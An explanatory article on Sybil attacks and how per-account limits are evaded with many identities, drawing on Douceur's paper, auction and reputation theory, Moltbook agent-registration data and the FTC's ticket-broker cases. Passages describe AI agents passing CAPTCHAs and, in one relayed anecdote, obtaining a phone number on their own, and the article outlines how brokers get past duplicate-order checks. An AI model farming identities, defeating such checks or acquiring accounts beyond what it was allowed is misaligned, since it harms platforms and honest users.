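# Evasion of per-agent limits through many identities

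## Caps, identities and the Sybil attack

Online platforms limit how much any one participant may do. For example, ticket sellers limit purchases per customer, AI companies limit requests per key, and forums limit posts per hour. Each of these limits is a cap, meaning a ceiling on what one counted unit may do in a period. The weak point is the counting, because someone who holds fifty accounts can keep each one under the cap and still do fifty times what the platform meant to allow one person. People did this long before there were AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks on someone's behalf), but agents have made it far easier to open and run dozens or even tens of thousands of accounts.

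Platforms cap usage for different reasons, and multiple accounts undermine some of those more than others. Mathub's *Rate Limiting*, the documentation of a collaboration site that admits bots, cites fair usage and platform stability. By default, the site allows each bot 60 requests a minute, with tighter limits on writing to the forum and the wiki. Stability depends on total load, so a platform concerned only with its servers can cap all traffic together, regardless of who sends it. To keep usage fair, a platform has to limit how much each person or company gets, and a per-bot cap does this only imperfectly because one person or company may run several bots.

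### What platforms count

An identity is anything that a platform counts as one participant. In practice it is usually one of these:

- an account, often with an email address or phone number attached
- an API key, the secret string that a program sends along with each request
- an agent ID, the name or number under which a platform or public registry lists one agent
- a wallet, the address that holds someone's cryptocurrency and tokens
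- a network address, such as the IP address from which requests arrive

These are all distinct from the owner, the person or organisation that controls the identity and gains from it, whatever name is on the account. The operator, who deploys an agent and sets its instructions, is usually also the owner, though a contractor may operate agents that a client owns. One owner can hold many identities, and several owners may share a network address, as when a whole office uses the same one.

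Blockchain registries make the gap between identities and owners unusually easy to measure, because anyone can look up which wallet holds which agent ID. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers 10,000 agent IDs, all registered within eight hours on 29 January 2026 and held by 394 wallets. The top ten wallets held 51.4% of the IDs. The largest held 779, so a rule of one vote per agent ID would have given it 779 votes. Since anyone can open more than one wallet, 394 is closer to an upper limit on the number of owners than to a count of them. Ownership seems to be more concentrated where bulk registration is easy. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of registered agents on Ethereum, but only 12.1% on another chain where hardly anyone registered agents in batches.

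### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one owner presents several identities as independent participants to collect influence or allowances intended for many. Each of these identities is called a Sybil identity. The name comes from *Sybil*, Flora Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the name to his colleague John Douceur. An earlier term, pseudospoofing, did not catch on.

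In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked how a computer could tell whether two strangers on a network were two different machines. He was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which ordinary machines store copies of each other's files or check each other's work. Keeping three copies of a file is a safeguard only if they are on three machines, rather than on one machine using three names. Nobody is in charge of such a system, so there is no register of identities to consult. But a machine can set each newcomer a task that uses up some resource: solving a computational puzzle within a time limit, storing a large block of data that can't be compressed, or answering a broadcast within a short interval.

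An old phone and a rack of servers can easily differ in resources by a factor of a thousand, and the test has to be easy enough for the weakest machine that the system wants to admit. Let *R*min be that machine's resources, *R* the attacker's, and *r* the ratio *R* / *R*min. The attacker can do the work of *r* such machines, so it can pass the test about *r* times and present about *r* identities. If each identity gets a cap of *c*, the attacker's real allowance is about *r* × *c*. A harder test lowers *r*, but only by shutting out honest people with weak machines.

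Even that bound holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If a system tests newcomers one at a time, as any site with a sign-up page does, an attacker can reuse the same computing power to pass the test for any number of identities. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for fresh excerpts of the stored data, but honest participants must then keep their disks full of test data too.

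Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not prevent the attack. If a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, an attacker who gets *q* identities accepted by any means can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with the weakest machine can gain extra identities if honest members run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, the attacker can present a new name to each group of ten in turn and finish with 100 accepted identities.

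Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority to certify that each identity belongs to a different party, a system can rule out the Sybil attack only under conditions that no large network meets. All participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test every identity at the same time, and the number of participants required to vouch for an identity would have to exceed the number of attackers in the whole system. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a later review of 90 papers, reports no general solution and lists resource tests as still the most common proposal.

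A ticket site or an AI company is a kind of central authority, but it does not entirely escape Douceur's result. Unlike the authority in Douceur's argument, a site that gives an account to anyone with an email address does not know which party is behind each identity. Many systems rely on someone else for that knowledge. Douceur's example was a storage network that named each machine partly by its IP address, and so relied implicitly on the bodies that allocate addresses. A privacy extension to the internet protocol threatened to remove much of the protection this gave, as a side effect.

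### Four routes past a cap

An owner who wants more than a single cap allows can open new identities. This is the basic Sybil attack, and how difficult it is depends on what sign-up requires.

An attacker can also buy, borrow or steal accounts that belong to real, separate people. Checking that a real person opened each account does not prevent this, because these accounts pass the check. Many accounts can also be stolen at once. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, left its database exposed within days of its launch. *Hacking Moltbook*, the disclosure by the cloud security firm Wiz, reports that the exposed data included access tokens for every registered agent. Anyone who found them could have posted through other people's agents.

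Splitting means dividing one activity among several identities so that each stays under its cap. It does not require false identities. A firm with two subsidiaries, or a person with a work account and a private one, can divide a large order between two legitimate accounts. More often, the owner has opened or bought the extra accounts for this purpose.

An owner can also evade a ban, which is in effect a cap of zero, by returning under a new identity. Such an owner may never hold two identities at once, in which case a search for accounts that act together will find nothing.

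Many owners, though, hold several identities without deceiving anyone. For example, a company might openly run 500 agents to handle its customers' mail. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, treats a system of agents governed by one organisation as the simplest of its three types of deployment. The company's agents are not Sybil identities, because the company doesn't present them as independent. If a platform knows that all 500 belong to one company, it can decide, based on the cap's purpose, whether the company should get 500 allowances or one. It can't make that decision about Sybil identities because it doesn't know they share an owner.

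Registration counts alone cannot separate honest multiplicity from the other kind. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes an account associated with a project called Nookplot that held 6,975 agent IDs. That looks like a Sybil farm until one follows the tokens: the account had passed 6,909 of them on to distinct addresses. (A few people could still control all of those addresses. The count of addresses does not settle it.)

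### What AI agents change

Douceur opens his paper with an epigraph from Judith Donath, a scholar of online communities, who wrote that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy did limit how many accounts people could run by hand, because somebody had to fill in the forms, remember each persona's character, and write posts that did not all sound alike. Tran (2026) points out in *Lessons from Moltbook* that troll farms and older bot networks still relied on human labour or on automation that broke easily.

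Copying an agent costs almost nothing. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) explains that on Moltbook a handful of text files written by a human set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. A second agent needs little more than a copy of those files and a new name. Running each agent uses computing time, however, so a large fleet costs money, and whether the extra allowance under a per-agent limit is worth that expense varies from market to market.

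Agents can also sign up for accounts themselves. Moltbook made agents solve a CAPTCHA (a small puzzle meant to hold back automated abuse) before they could post, but 10a Labs note that a language model could get past it. *Agents Unleashed* relays one user's story that his agent had obtained a phone number by itself, connected it to a voice service and called him in the morning. This is a single anecdote from an enthusiast, but it has some relevance because many sites treat a phone number as a sign that the user is a person.

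### The Moltbook figures

The most-quoted numbers on agents and their owners come from the Wiz disclosure. On 31 January 2026, Wiz told Moltbook that outsiders could read its production database. The database held about 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents per owner. Tran and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) both cite Wiz for these figures, so they are not independent counts.

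The instruction file that Moltbook gives to agents lists caps of 100 requests a minute, 10 posts an hour and 50 comments an hour. These caps apply to each agent separately, so the average owner, with 88 agents, could in theory make 880 posts and 4,400 comments an hour without any agent breaking the rules.

The average is a poor description of a typical owner. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher, had registered many of the accounts himself as a test. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* puts the number at 500,000, all registered through a single agent, while *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), published a few days later, puts it at 1 million. If the total of 1.5 million includes those accounts, the other owners averaged about 59 agents each by eWeek's figure and about 29 by Huamani's. Wiz did not publish the distribution of agents per owner, but it may well have been as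 lopsided as in the Ethereum data, where the mean was 25 agent IDs per wallet and one wallet had 779.

It is also unclear how many of the 1.5 million agents had an owner. Moltbook's instructions tell the human to claim an agent by posting a verification message on the social network X, and they state a limit of "One bot per X account". If Moltbook had enforced that rule, no X account could have held 88 agents, and nearly all of the 1.5 million would have been unclaimed registrations. Li writes that one human account could control hundreds of agents, which suggests that Moltbook did not enforce the rule. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional, which suggests that many agents had no owner on file. Both may be true, and dividing 1.5 million by 17,000 doesn't show how many agents were unclaimed and how many shared an owner. The figure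 of 17,000 owners is also uncertain, because someone with three X accounts could appear as three owners.

Most of the registered agents did nothing. Li's data cover 55,932 agents that posted or commented over fourteen days. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, collected the output of 181,585 agents up to mid-June, although the site's counter had passed 2.8 million months earlier. The active count is the better guide to what owners did, but the registered total is relevant to what they could have done, since a dormant agent with a valid key can start posting at any time.

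Nagli's test is stronger evidence than the ratio. Wiz found no rate limit on registration, and Nagli told Nolan that he could register a million agents in minutes (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). However many agents the typical owner had, a per-agent cap could not in practice limit an owner who wanted to register more agents.

The largest flood that Li documents came from only four accounts. They produced 131,399 comments, 32.4% of the comments in the first part of the data, nearly all on 5 February. Where two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, and Li infers that one person controlled all four. Their comments were more varied than the norm, which would fit either several operators or one who varied the prompts. A cap of 50 comments an hour would have limited four accounts to 4,800 comments that day. They wrote about 118,000,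 so Moltbook either had not yet introduced the cap or was not enforcing it. With the cap in force, the same flood would have taken 99 accounts, and anyone with a short script could register accounts.

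## When splitting pays

An owner who wants *Q* units per period under a cap of *c* units per identity needs *Q*/*c* identities, rounded up. The figure of 99 accounts for the Moltbook flood comes from this formula. Whether the accounts are worth having depends on what they cost, what they bring in and how long they last.

### The break-even point

Let *v* be the value to the owner of each extra unit, after paying whatever the platform charges for it. In ticket resale, for example, *v* is the resale price minus the original price and any fees. Let *k* be the cost of one more identity, and *T* the number of periods it lasts before the platform blocks it. An identity that uses its whole cap brings in *v* × *c* per period, so one more identity pays when

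*v* × *c* × *T* > *k*

If the identity is an AI agent whose computing time costs *r* per period, the left side becomes (*v* × *c* − *r*) × *T*.

Suppose a service caps each account at 10 units a week. Each unit earns the owner 50 cents, a new account costs $20, and the service takes eight weeks to block it. An account used to its cap brings in $40 in that time, for a profit of $20. An owner who wants 93 units a week would need ten accounts, but the tenth would carry only three units a week and bring in $12, less than it costs. The owner therefore stops at nine accounts and makes $180.

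| Case | Weekly cap | Cost of an account | Weeks before a block | Account brings in | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | $20 | 8 | $40 | $20 |
| Half the cap | 5 | $20 | 8 | $20 | $0 |
| Twice the cap | 20 | $20 | 8 | $80 | $60 |
| Three times the cost | 10 | $60 | 8 | $40 | −$20 |
| A block after two weeks | 10 | $20 | 2 | $10 | −$10 |

A higher cap makes each extra account more profitable, until the cap reaches the 93 units the owner wants and one account is enough.

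Halving the cap, doubling the price of an account, or halving the time the platform takes to block one would each bring the extra account exactly to break-even, but these changes burden different people. The lower cap would limit an honest customer who used eight units a week to five. At an account price of $40, that customer would pay once and recover the money in ten weeks, but someone who needs the service for only a month would not recover it. Quicker blocking doesn't affect honest customers unless the platform blocks some of them by mistake.

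The inequality assumes that each account's lifetime is independent of the others, which is often wrong, because a platform that finds one account may find the rest through it. Suppose every additional account shortens the life of the whole group by half a week. Four accounts then last 6.5 weeks and make a total profit of $50. Five accounts last six weeks and also make $50, so the fifth adds nothing to the total. Each of the five still earns $10 more than it cost, so an owner who followed the inequality alone would continue to eight. Even a modest risk of group detection can therefore keep the number of accounts small.

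### Rules that reward splitting

Like hard caps, prices can treat a divided activity differently from a combined one. If a platform charges one account *f*(*q*) for *q* units, splitting saves money whenever *f*(*q*₁) + *f*(*q*₂) is less than *f*(*q*₁ + *q*₂). Splitting saves nothing under a linear fee of one cent per request, since 5,000 requests cost $50 whether they come from one account or fifty. Volume discounts give owners a reason to pool their accounts.

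A free allowance per account gives users a reason to split. If the first 1,000 requests on each account are free and the rest cost a cent each, 5,000 requests cost $40 on one account and nothing when divided evenly among five. Each extra account saves at most $10 per period, so *v* × *c* is $10 for this rule and the same break-even condition applies.

In a lottery with *M* other entries, an owner with *N* entries wins with probability *N*/(*N* + *M*). Against 99 others, one entry has a 1% chance and ten have about 9%. Each further entry adds less than the one before, because the owner increasingly competes with their own entries. If the prize is worth $1,000 and each identity costs $5, the owner's expected profit is highest at 42 entries. The owner's chance is then about 30%, and each honest entrant's chance has fallen from 1% to 0.7%. If the other entrants do the same, everyone's chance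 returns to 1%, but they have all paid for the extra identities.

Quadratic voting is more vulnerable to splitting. Casting *n* votes on one question costs *n*² credits, so people can express a strong preference, but each extra vote costs more than the last. Spreading the votes evenly over *m* identities cuts the cost to *n*²/*m*. One hundred votes cost 10,000 credits from one identity and 1,000 from ten. If each new identity costs *k* credits, the cheapest plan uses *n*/√*k* identities and costs 2*n*√*k* in total. At 25 credits per identity, that means 20 identities with five votes each, for 1,000 credits including the identities. The total then rises in proportion to *n*, at ten credits a vote, so only people who stay with one identity face the quadratic cost.

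When each identity gets one vote, an agent gains a full vote for every identity it adds. Splitting gains nothing under one vote per token, since 1,000 tokens carry 1,000 votes whether they are held in one wallet or fifty. However, token voting allocates votes by wealth instead of by person, which many communities would not want.

### False names in auctions

An auction can reward a bidder for using extra names even if it has no cap. A combinatorial auction sells several goods at once and lets people bid on bundles, which helps a buyer who wants two goods only as a pair. In the best-known design, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, the goods go to whichever combination of bidders values them most, and each winner pays the loss that their presence causes everyone else. As long as each person bids under one name, nobody can gain by misstating what the goods are worth to them.

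Two goods are for sale. Bidder 1 values each at 6 and both at 12. Bidder 2 wants only the pair and values it at 8. Under one name, bidder 1 wins both goods and pays 8, the value bidder 2 would have gained by winning the pair if bidder 1 were absent.

Now let bidder 1 bid 6 for the first good under one name and 6 for the second under another. If the first name were absent, the best use of the goods would be to give bidder 2 the pair, worth 8. With the first name present, the only other participant to get anything is the second name, which gets a good worth 6. The first name therefore pays 8 − 6 = 2. The second name likewise pays 2, so bidder 1 gets the same two goods for 4. The saving arises because the formula subtracts the value of one name's good from the other name's payment, as if the two names were different people.

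Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call an auction false-name-proof if bidding one's true values under a single name is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others do. VCG is not false-name-proof. They also prove that no combinatorial auction can be both false-name-proof and efficient, where efficient means the goods always go to the people who value them most.

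Using the same numbers, suppose three separate people bid for two goods. One wants only the first good and values it at 6, another wants only the second and values it at 6, and the third wants the pair and values it at 8. An efficient auction gives the goods to the first two people. The first person would still have won with a value just above 2, because 2 + 6 equals the rival's 8. Someone with that value would not pay more than it, and the first person could pretend to have that lower value, so the auction can charge at most about 2 for the first good. The same reasoning limits the price of the second good to about 2.

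Next, replace the first two people with one who values each good at 6. The auction can't charge this person more than about 4 for both, or bidding under two names would be cheaper. Now suppose the person values each good at only 3, and the pair at 6. An efficient auction must give the pair to the rival, who values it at 8. But by claiming to value each good at 6, the person can win both for about 4 and gain about 2. So an efficient auction can't remove the incentive to use false names without giving people a reason to misstate their values.

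The proof assumes that bidders know their own values and can weigh them directly against money. They can invent names but can't impersonate another real bidder, and the auctioneer does not know who holds which names. The model has no *k* and no *T*, so extra names are free and nobody detects them. In the example above, bidder 1 saves 4 by splitting and would not split if a second name cost 5.

The result also applies to auctions that must handle every possible set of values, which many sales don't have to do. Yokoo and colleagues show that VCG is false-name-proof if a bidder's contribution to the total value never grows when more bidders join. The two-good example breaks this condition. Against bidder 2 alone, a bid of 6 for one good adds nothing to the total, but once a second name has bid 6 for the other good, it adds 4. The condition holds for identical units when each further unit is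 worth no more than the last. A dealer who wants many interchangeable tickets would gain nothing from extra names in such an auction, although a family that wants four seats or none could break the condition. But a VCG sale also lets one rich buyer take everything, and if the seller adds a cap per customer to prevent that, buyers again have a reason to split.

Another way around the theorem is to give up guaranteed efficiency. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes an auction that does this and withstands false names. In simulations, it produced more total value than always selling the goods as one bundle, which is a fairly weak baseline.

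### Large markets

*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) examines whether a large market removes the gain from splitting in BRACE, a mechanism for exchanging bundles of indivisible goods without money. A single identity has little effect on prices in a large market, and BRACE's designers had proved that what any one identity can gain by misreporting its preferences shrinks towards zero as the market grows.

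Nag proves that the same protection extends to owners if every owner's share of the identities also shrinks towards zero. An owner who keeps 1% of the identities does not lose influence on prices as the market grows. If that owner can profit by shifting prices, the gain persists however large the market becomes. BRACE's fairness guarantee rules out certain kinds of justified envy between identities, but Nag shows that the allocation can still be unfair between the owners behind them.

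There is also a version of the break-even condition. In a market of *n* identities, Nag finds that fake ones don't pay if each costs at least

*K* × *n*^(−1/2 + ε) + *A*/*n*

where *K* and *A* are constants that depend on the market and ε is a small positive number. The first term covers what an identity gains by misreporting, and the second covers its effect on prices. Both fall as *n* grows, so a large market can deter Sybil identities with a lower charge on each. Nag gives no values for *K* and *A*, however, so the formula does not yet yield a price in dollars.

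These results require that demand respond smoothly to changes in who takes part and that exactly one set of prices clear the market. Nag acknowledges that BRACE's design guarantees neither condition. Where they fail, a small group of fake identities might swing prices sharply, and Nag can limit the expected gain only by assuming that such markets are rare. In the extreme case there may be no equilibrium, because a good in fixed supply runs out if one owner keeps adding identities that must each receive some minimum amount of it.

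### Reputation scores

A platform that can't count owners might try to give weight only to accounts that others rate well. But Sybil identities can rate each other, and Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that this defeats every symmetric reputation score. A score is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves their reputations unchanged, as is true of PageRank, the formula behind Google's early search rankings.

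In the proof, an attacker builds a copy of the entire network out of Sybil identities, with the same ratings among the copies as among the originals. A symmetric score depends only on the pattern of ratings, so the attacker's copy of the best-rated account scores as high as the original. Like the auction theorem, the proof assumes that identities are free. At ten cents per identity, copying a network of a million accounts would cost $100,000. A cheaper attack may or may not work, depending on the score.

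The theorem does not apply to scores that start from a trusted account. For example, a maximum-flow score treats ratings as pipes of limited width and measures how much trust can flow from the judging account to the one being judged. If honest users' ratings let 5 units of trust through to the attacker, each of the attacker's Sybil identities can score at most 5.

That satisfies Cheng and Friedman's definition, under which no Sybil identity may do better than the attacker could have done alone. But the definition limits each identity's score and not the total, and Stannat, Ileri and colleagues point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that the scores add up. If one hundred Sybil identities each score 5, and every score entitles its holder to some help from the network, the attacker gets that help a hundred times by splitting.

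Stannat and colleagues compare the sum of the Sybil identities' scores with the score the attacker would have if those identities were merged into one account. They call an attack strongly beneficial if that ratio can grow without limit as the attacker adds identities, and maximum flow allows such attacks. Their standard is still lenient, since a scoring method can pass even if an attacker gets ten times what they earned, as long as the multiple stops growing. They also rely on some outside mechanism to keep honest users' reports truthful, and they don't consider whether scores encourage anyone to contribute, so a method that gave everyone a score of zero would pass.

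Later work tends to treat Sybil resistance as a trade-off with other aims. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) see a tension between resisting Sybil identities completely, doing without trusted parties and keeping the system general, so *MeritRank* aims to tolerate such identities while limiting what they gain. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) weighs resistance to fake nodes against how much the defence distorts the ranking of real ones.

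### What cheap names cost newcomers

A person with a bad reputation can also abandon it and come back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) argue in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that this harms honest newcomers, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2 and the victim loses 1, while two cheats get nothing. Everyone can see the full record of every name. Each period, a fraction α of the members leaves and is replaced by the same number of newcomers. If names were permanent, the threat of punishment at the next meeting would keep everyone cooperating, but when names are free, a cheat returns as a newcomer.

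One remedy is to have newcomers cooperate even though established members cheat them with probability *q*. An established member who cheats another gains 1 now. The cheat then has a 1 − α chance of still being around next period, and must spend that period as a newcomer, which is worth *q* × (2 − α) less than being established. Established members therefore stay honest with each other if *q* is at least 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

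If a tenth of the community turns over each period (α = 0.1), established members must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. Established members gain much of what newcomers lose, but the community as a whole still loses α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would produce, or about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. Everyone could instead threaten to stop cooperating permanently after any offence. Newcomers would then not have to be cheated, but a single mistake would end cooperation for the whole community.

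An entry fee avoids the mistreatment but can shut out poorer people. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich members care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones, and α is again a tenth. If one unit of money is worth one point to a poor member, the fee would have to be at least 111 units to deter a rich member from cheating and re-registering. A poor member can expect only about 10 points from an entire membership, so would never join. The $60 accounts in the table would create the same problem if some customers had little to gain from the service. Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community. This restores cooperation without dues or fees, but someone has to check that nobody gets two.

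The model covers people who replace one name with another, and nobody in it gains by holding several names at once. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) treats replacing a name and holding several as separate threats. Dues do raise *k* for an owner with fifty accounts, who has to pay them on each account, but the 58% figure doesn't show how high the dues would have to be. The model also gives everyone an accurate public record of who cheated whom, which few real platforms have.

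Dues may also be a weaker barrier to AI agents than to people. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. New agents get the minimum voting weight and can't review contributions until they have completed a set number of interactions and earned a good enough score. Johnson expects agents to move up the tiers much faster than people would, because taking part requires so little of them, and presents this as an advantage. It would also help a Sybil owner, who could put hundreds of agents through the newcomer stage at once. Johnson argues only informally that the tiers resist Sybil attacks and leaves a full analysis of adversaries to later work. Dues in the form of routine work would probably have to be far heavier for agents than for people to place the same burden on an owner.

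## Purchase limits on tickets and sneakers

Ticket resale is a good test of the break-even condition because US court filings show how many accounts particular brokers held, what they bought and how much they made. Most of these figures are allegations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and none of the cases below has gone to trial. There is less dispute about what the brokers did than about whether it was legal. Pollstar notes that one broker, Key Investment Group, admitted in its own lawsuit to the tactics that the FTC calls illegal.

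### How sellers enforce a limit

If a concert has a limit of six tickets per customer, the simplest control is a quantity menu that stops at six, but that limits only a single order. The seller also has to detect when one buyer places several orders. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), which opened the case against Key, describes how Ticketmaster, the largest US ticket seller, does this. Ticketmaster monitors the name, billing address, account, IP address and browser cookies behind each purchase, and since 2021 the card number too. Sometimes it also texts a code to the phone number on the account. Its purchase policy required each account to belong to a unique individual and banned using several accounts to exceed a limit.

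These checks work by finding details that two orders share. Brokers get past them by giving each account its own name, card number, phone number and network address. These are all easy to multiply. For example, card companies issue virtual card numbers, and a proxy service can make orders from one office appear to come from many places.

Brokers also use accounts that other people opened. The FTC alleges that Key bought hundreds of accounts from strangers, some of whom it recruited with flyers in Baltimore. The flyers offered $5 for opening an account and another $5 to $20 each time the account received a presale code.

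### What an account earned

The FTC sued Key in August 2025, alleging that the company created, bought or otherwise obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts between November 2020 and January 2024. Key allegedly used 49 of them to buy 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert in Las Vegas that had a six-ticket limit. That is an average of 5.6 per account, so every account could have stayed within the limit.

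Key allegedly used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets to a Bruce Springsteen concert that had a four-ticket limit. At four tickets each, those accounts could have bought only 1,108, so some must have exceeded the limit individually. This suggests that Ticketmaster did not always enforce the limit even on a single account.

According to the FTC, between November 2022 and December 2023 Key bought at least 379,776 tickets for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million. The $7 million difference, spread over 13,000 accounts, is a gross margin of about $540 per account.

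This is only a rough estimate. The account total covers 38 months and the sales cover 14, so if Key used only half of the accounts in those 14 months, the margin per account was twice as high. The $57 million also includes tickets that Key had not yet resold, so the final margin may have been larger, but Key had to pay wages and other running costs out of that margin.

The complaint's figures for large purchases of tickets to concerts and other non-sports events are better matched. Key allegedly paid $46.8 million for 321,286 of these tickets and resold them for $52.4 million. The gain was about $18 a ticket, or 12%. Spread over 13,000 accounts, that is about $440 each, though the per-account figure has the same problem with the number of accounts.

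Profits varied widely between events. Key allegedly made $1.2 million on 2,280 tickets to Taylor Swift concerts, or about $534 a ticket. That was a fifth of the gain on the larger set, from fewer than 1% as many tickets. The margin was about $2,400 per account at the Las Vegas concert and about $75 at the Springsteen concert.

An account from the flyers cost Key between $10 and $25, including the payment for one presale code. Even at the Springsteen concert, an average account would have covered that cost in one night, before wages and other expenses. Accounts could also last for years. The FTC alleges that by September 2018 Ticketmaster had determined that Key controlled more than 3,100 active, fictitious accounts. Key was still buying tickets on a large scale five years later. In the break-even condition, the lifetime *T* depends on how quickly the seller finds an account and what it does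 afterward.

### The dispute over the BOTS Act

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, makes it illegal to circumvent the technological controls that ticket issuers use to enforce posted purchase limits. It also prohibits selling tickets obtained this way if the seller took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The FTC had enforced the Act only once before a March 2025 executive order on ticketing, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026).

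Key's main argument is that the Act covers only bots, and that Key used people. The FTC replied that neither "bot" nor "bots" appears in the Act except in its acronym. Judge George Russell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland agreed in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), noting that the Act applies to "any person". Senator Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, and Senator Ben Ray Luján, who supported it, had told the court that they never meant to limit the Act to bots. On this reading, a broker that replaced its staff with AI agents would gain no legal advantage.

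The company also argues that purchase limits apply to individuals, not firms. If so, a broker with 40 employees could buy 240 tickets under a limit of six. Ticketmaster's policy partly supports this because it tied each account to an individual rather than an employer. But the argument doesn't justify Key's use of accounts in invented names, or explain why a few dozen employees would need thousands of accounts.

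Key's third argument may be harder to reject. Key Investment Group's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) contends that Ticketmaster had known about and approved Key's conduct since at least 2018. The motion relies partly on an email exchange that the FTC attached to its own complaint. In February 2024, someone at Key wrote to Ticketmaster under a false name, admitted to buying 61 tickets for a Bad Bunny concert with a limit of six, and asked the company to cancel them. A support agent replied that the limit applied per account and that purchases with different accounts and cards were "within the guidelines". The agent refused a refund and suggested reselling the tickets.

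That answer contradicted Ticketmaster's written policy. It is weak evidence of what Key believed when it bought most of its tickets, because Key sent the email after learning that the FTC was investigating. Still, the exchange is awkward for Ticketmaster, because a broker admitted breaking the limit and received advice on selling the tickets.

Russell refused to dismiss the FTC's case on 29 April 2026. He held that the Act applies however vigorously a seller enforces its limits, and left the question of whether Ticketmaster condoned the accounts for a later stage. He had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that Key broke the law. (The opinion also gives the number of tickets as 107,265. In the complaint, that is the number of purchases, which yielded the 379,776 tickets.)

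Key had sued the FTC in July 2025, a month before the FTC sued Key. In June 2026 the court reversed an earlier decision and dismissed Key's suit because Key could raise its constitutional arguments in the FTC's case (Koenig, 2026, *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case*). The court will now decide in the FTC's case whether Key is liable.

### Why a seller might tolerate brokers

A company that runs both the original sale and a resale market can earn two fees on one ticket. Suppose it charges 20% each time. If a fan buys a $100 ticket and goes to the concert, the company earns $20. If a broker buys the ticket and resells it on the same site for $150, the company earns $20 on the first sale and $30 on the second. Strictly enforcing the purchase limit would cost it the second fee.

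In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that the companies had acted on this incentive. The FTC cites an internal email in which a senior executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" to brokers who exceed limits. It also alleges that Ticketmaster decided against third-party identity checks in 2021 because they were "too effective". Ticketmaster also offered brokers a program called TradeDesk, which gathers tickets from many accounts into one interface. If TradeDesk works as the FTC describes, Ticketmaster could see which accounts belonged to the same broker without investigating.

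An internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events. A 2018 slide, which the FTC reproduced in its complaint against Key, breaks down these totals by broker. Key had half of the accounts but 13% of the tickets. Another broker held 43,935 tickets in just 83 accounts, more than 500 per account, so a search for the brokers with the most accounts would have missed one of the largest buyers.

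The slide warned of "serious negative economic impact" if Ticketmaster moved to an eight-ticket limit "across the board". For the five brokers, it estimated a potential loss of about $7.7 million in transactions and just under $1 million in operating income. Ticketmaster's customers spent more than $82.6 billion from 2019 to 2024, so losing these five brokers' business alone would hardly have been serious. Presumably the warning reflected the much larger number of brokers that a general limit would affect.

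Live Nation denies wrongdoing. According to *Ticketmaster seeks to end US FTC's ticket resale case* (Godoy, 2026), its main legal argument is that Congress wrote the BOTS Act to help ticket sellers against abusive resellers, and that the Act does not apply to the sellers themselves. This argument faces a difficulty because the Act prohibits selling tickets that one knows, or should know, were improperly obtained, and Ticketmaster runs a resale market.

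In its defense, the company also says it has invested more than $1 billion against scalping since 2010 and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025, according to *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* (Houghton, 2026). These figures do not answer the allegation, because Ticketmaster could have fought bots in earnest while tolerating brokers it knew. One program can make thousands of attempts, so the daily count is a poor measure of how many buyers were behind them or how many tickets they would have bought. The count also leaves out brokers whose employees place orders by hand.

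Live Nation's stronger argument is that the FTC's theory would discourage sellers from setting purchase limits. A seller with no limits has no controls for anyone to circumvent, and so no exposure under the Act. The company warns that if sellers become liable whenever a broker gets around a limit, some will abandon limits or close their resale markets. This is a weakness in a law that protects only the limits a seller chooses to post. But the FTC alleges that Live Nation knew who the brokers were, helped them manage their tickets and profited from the resale. A court could hold a seller liable for that without penalising one that made an honest effort to enforce its limits and failed.

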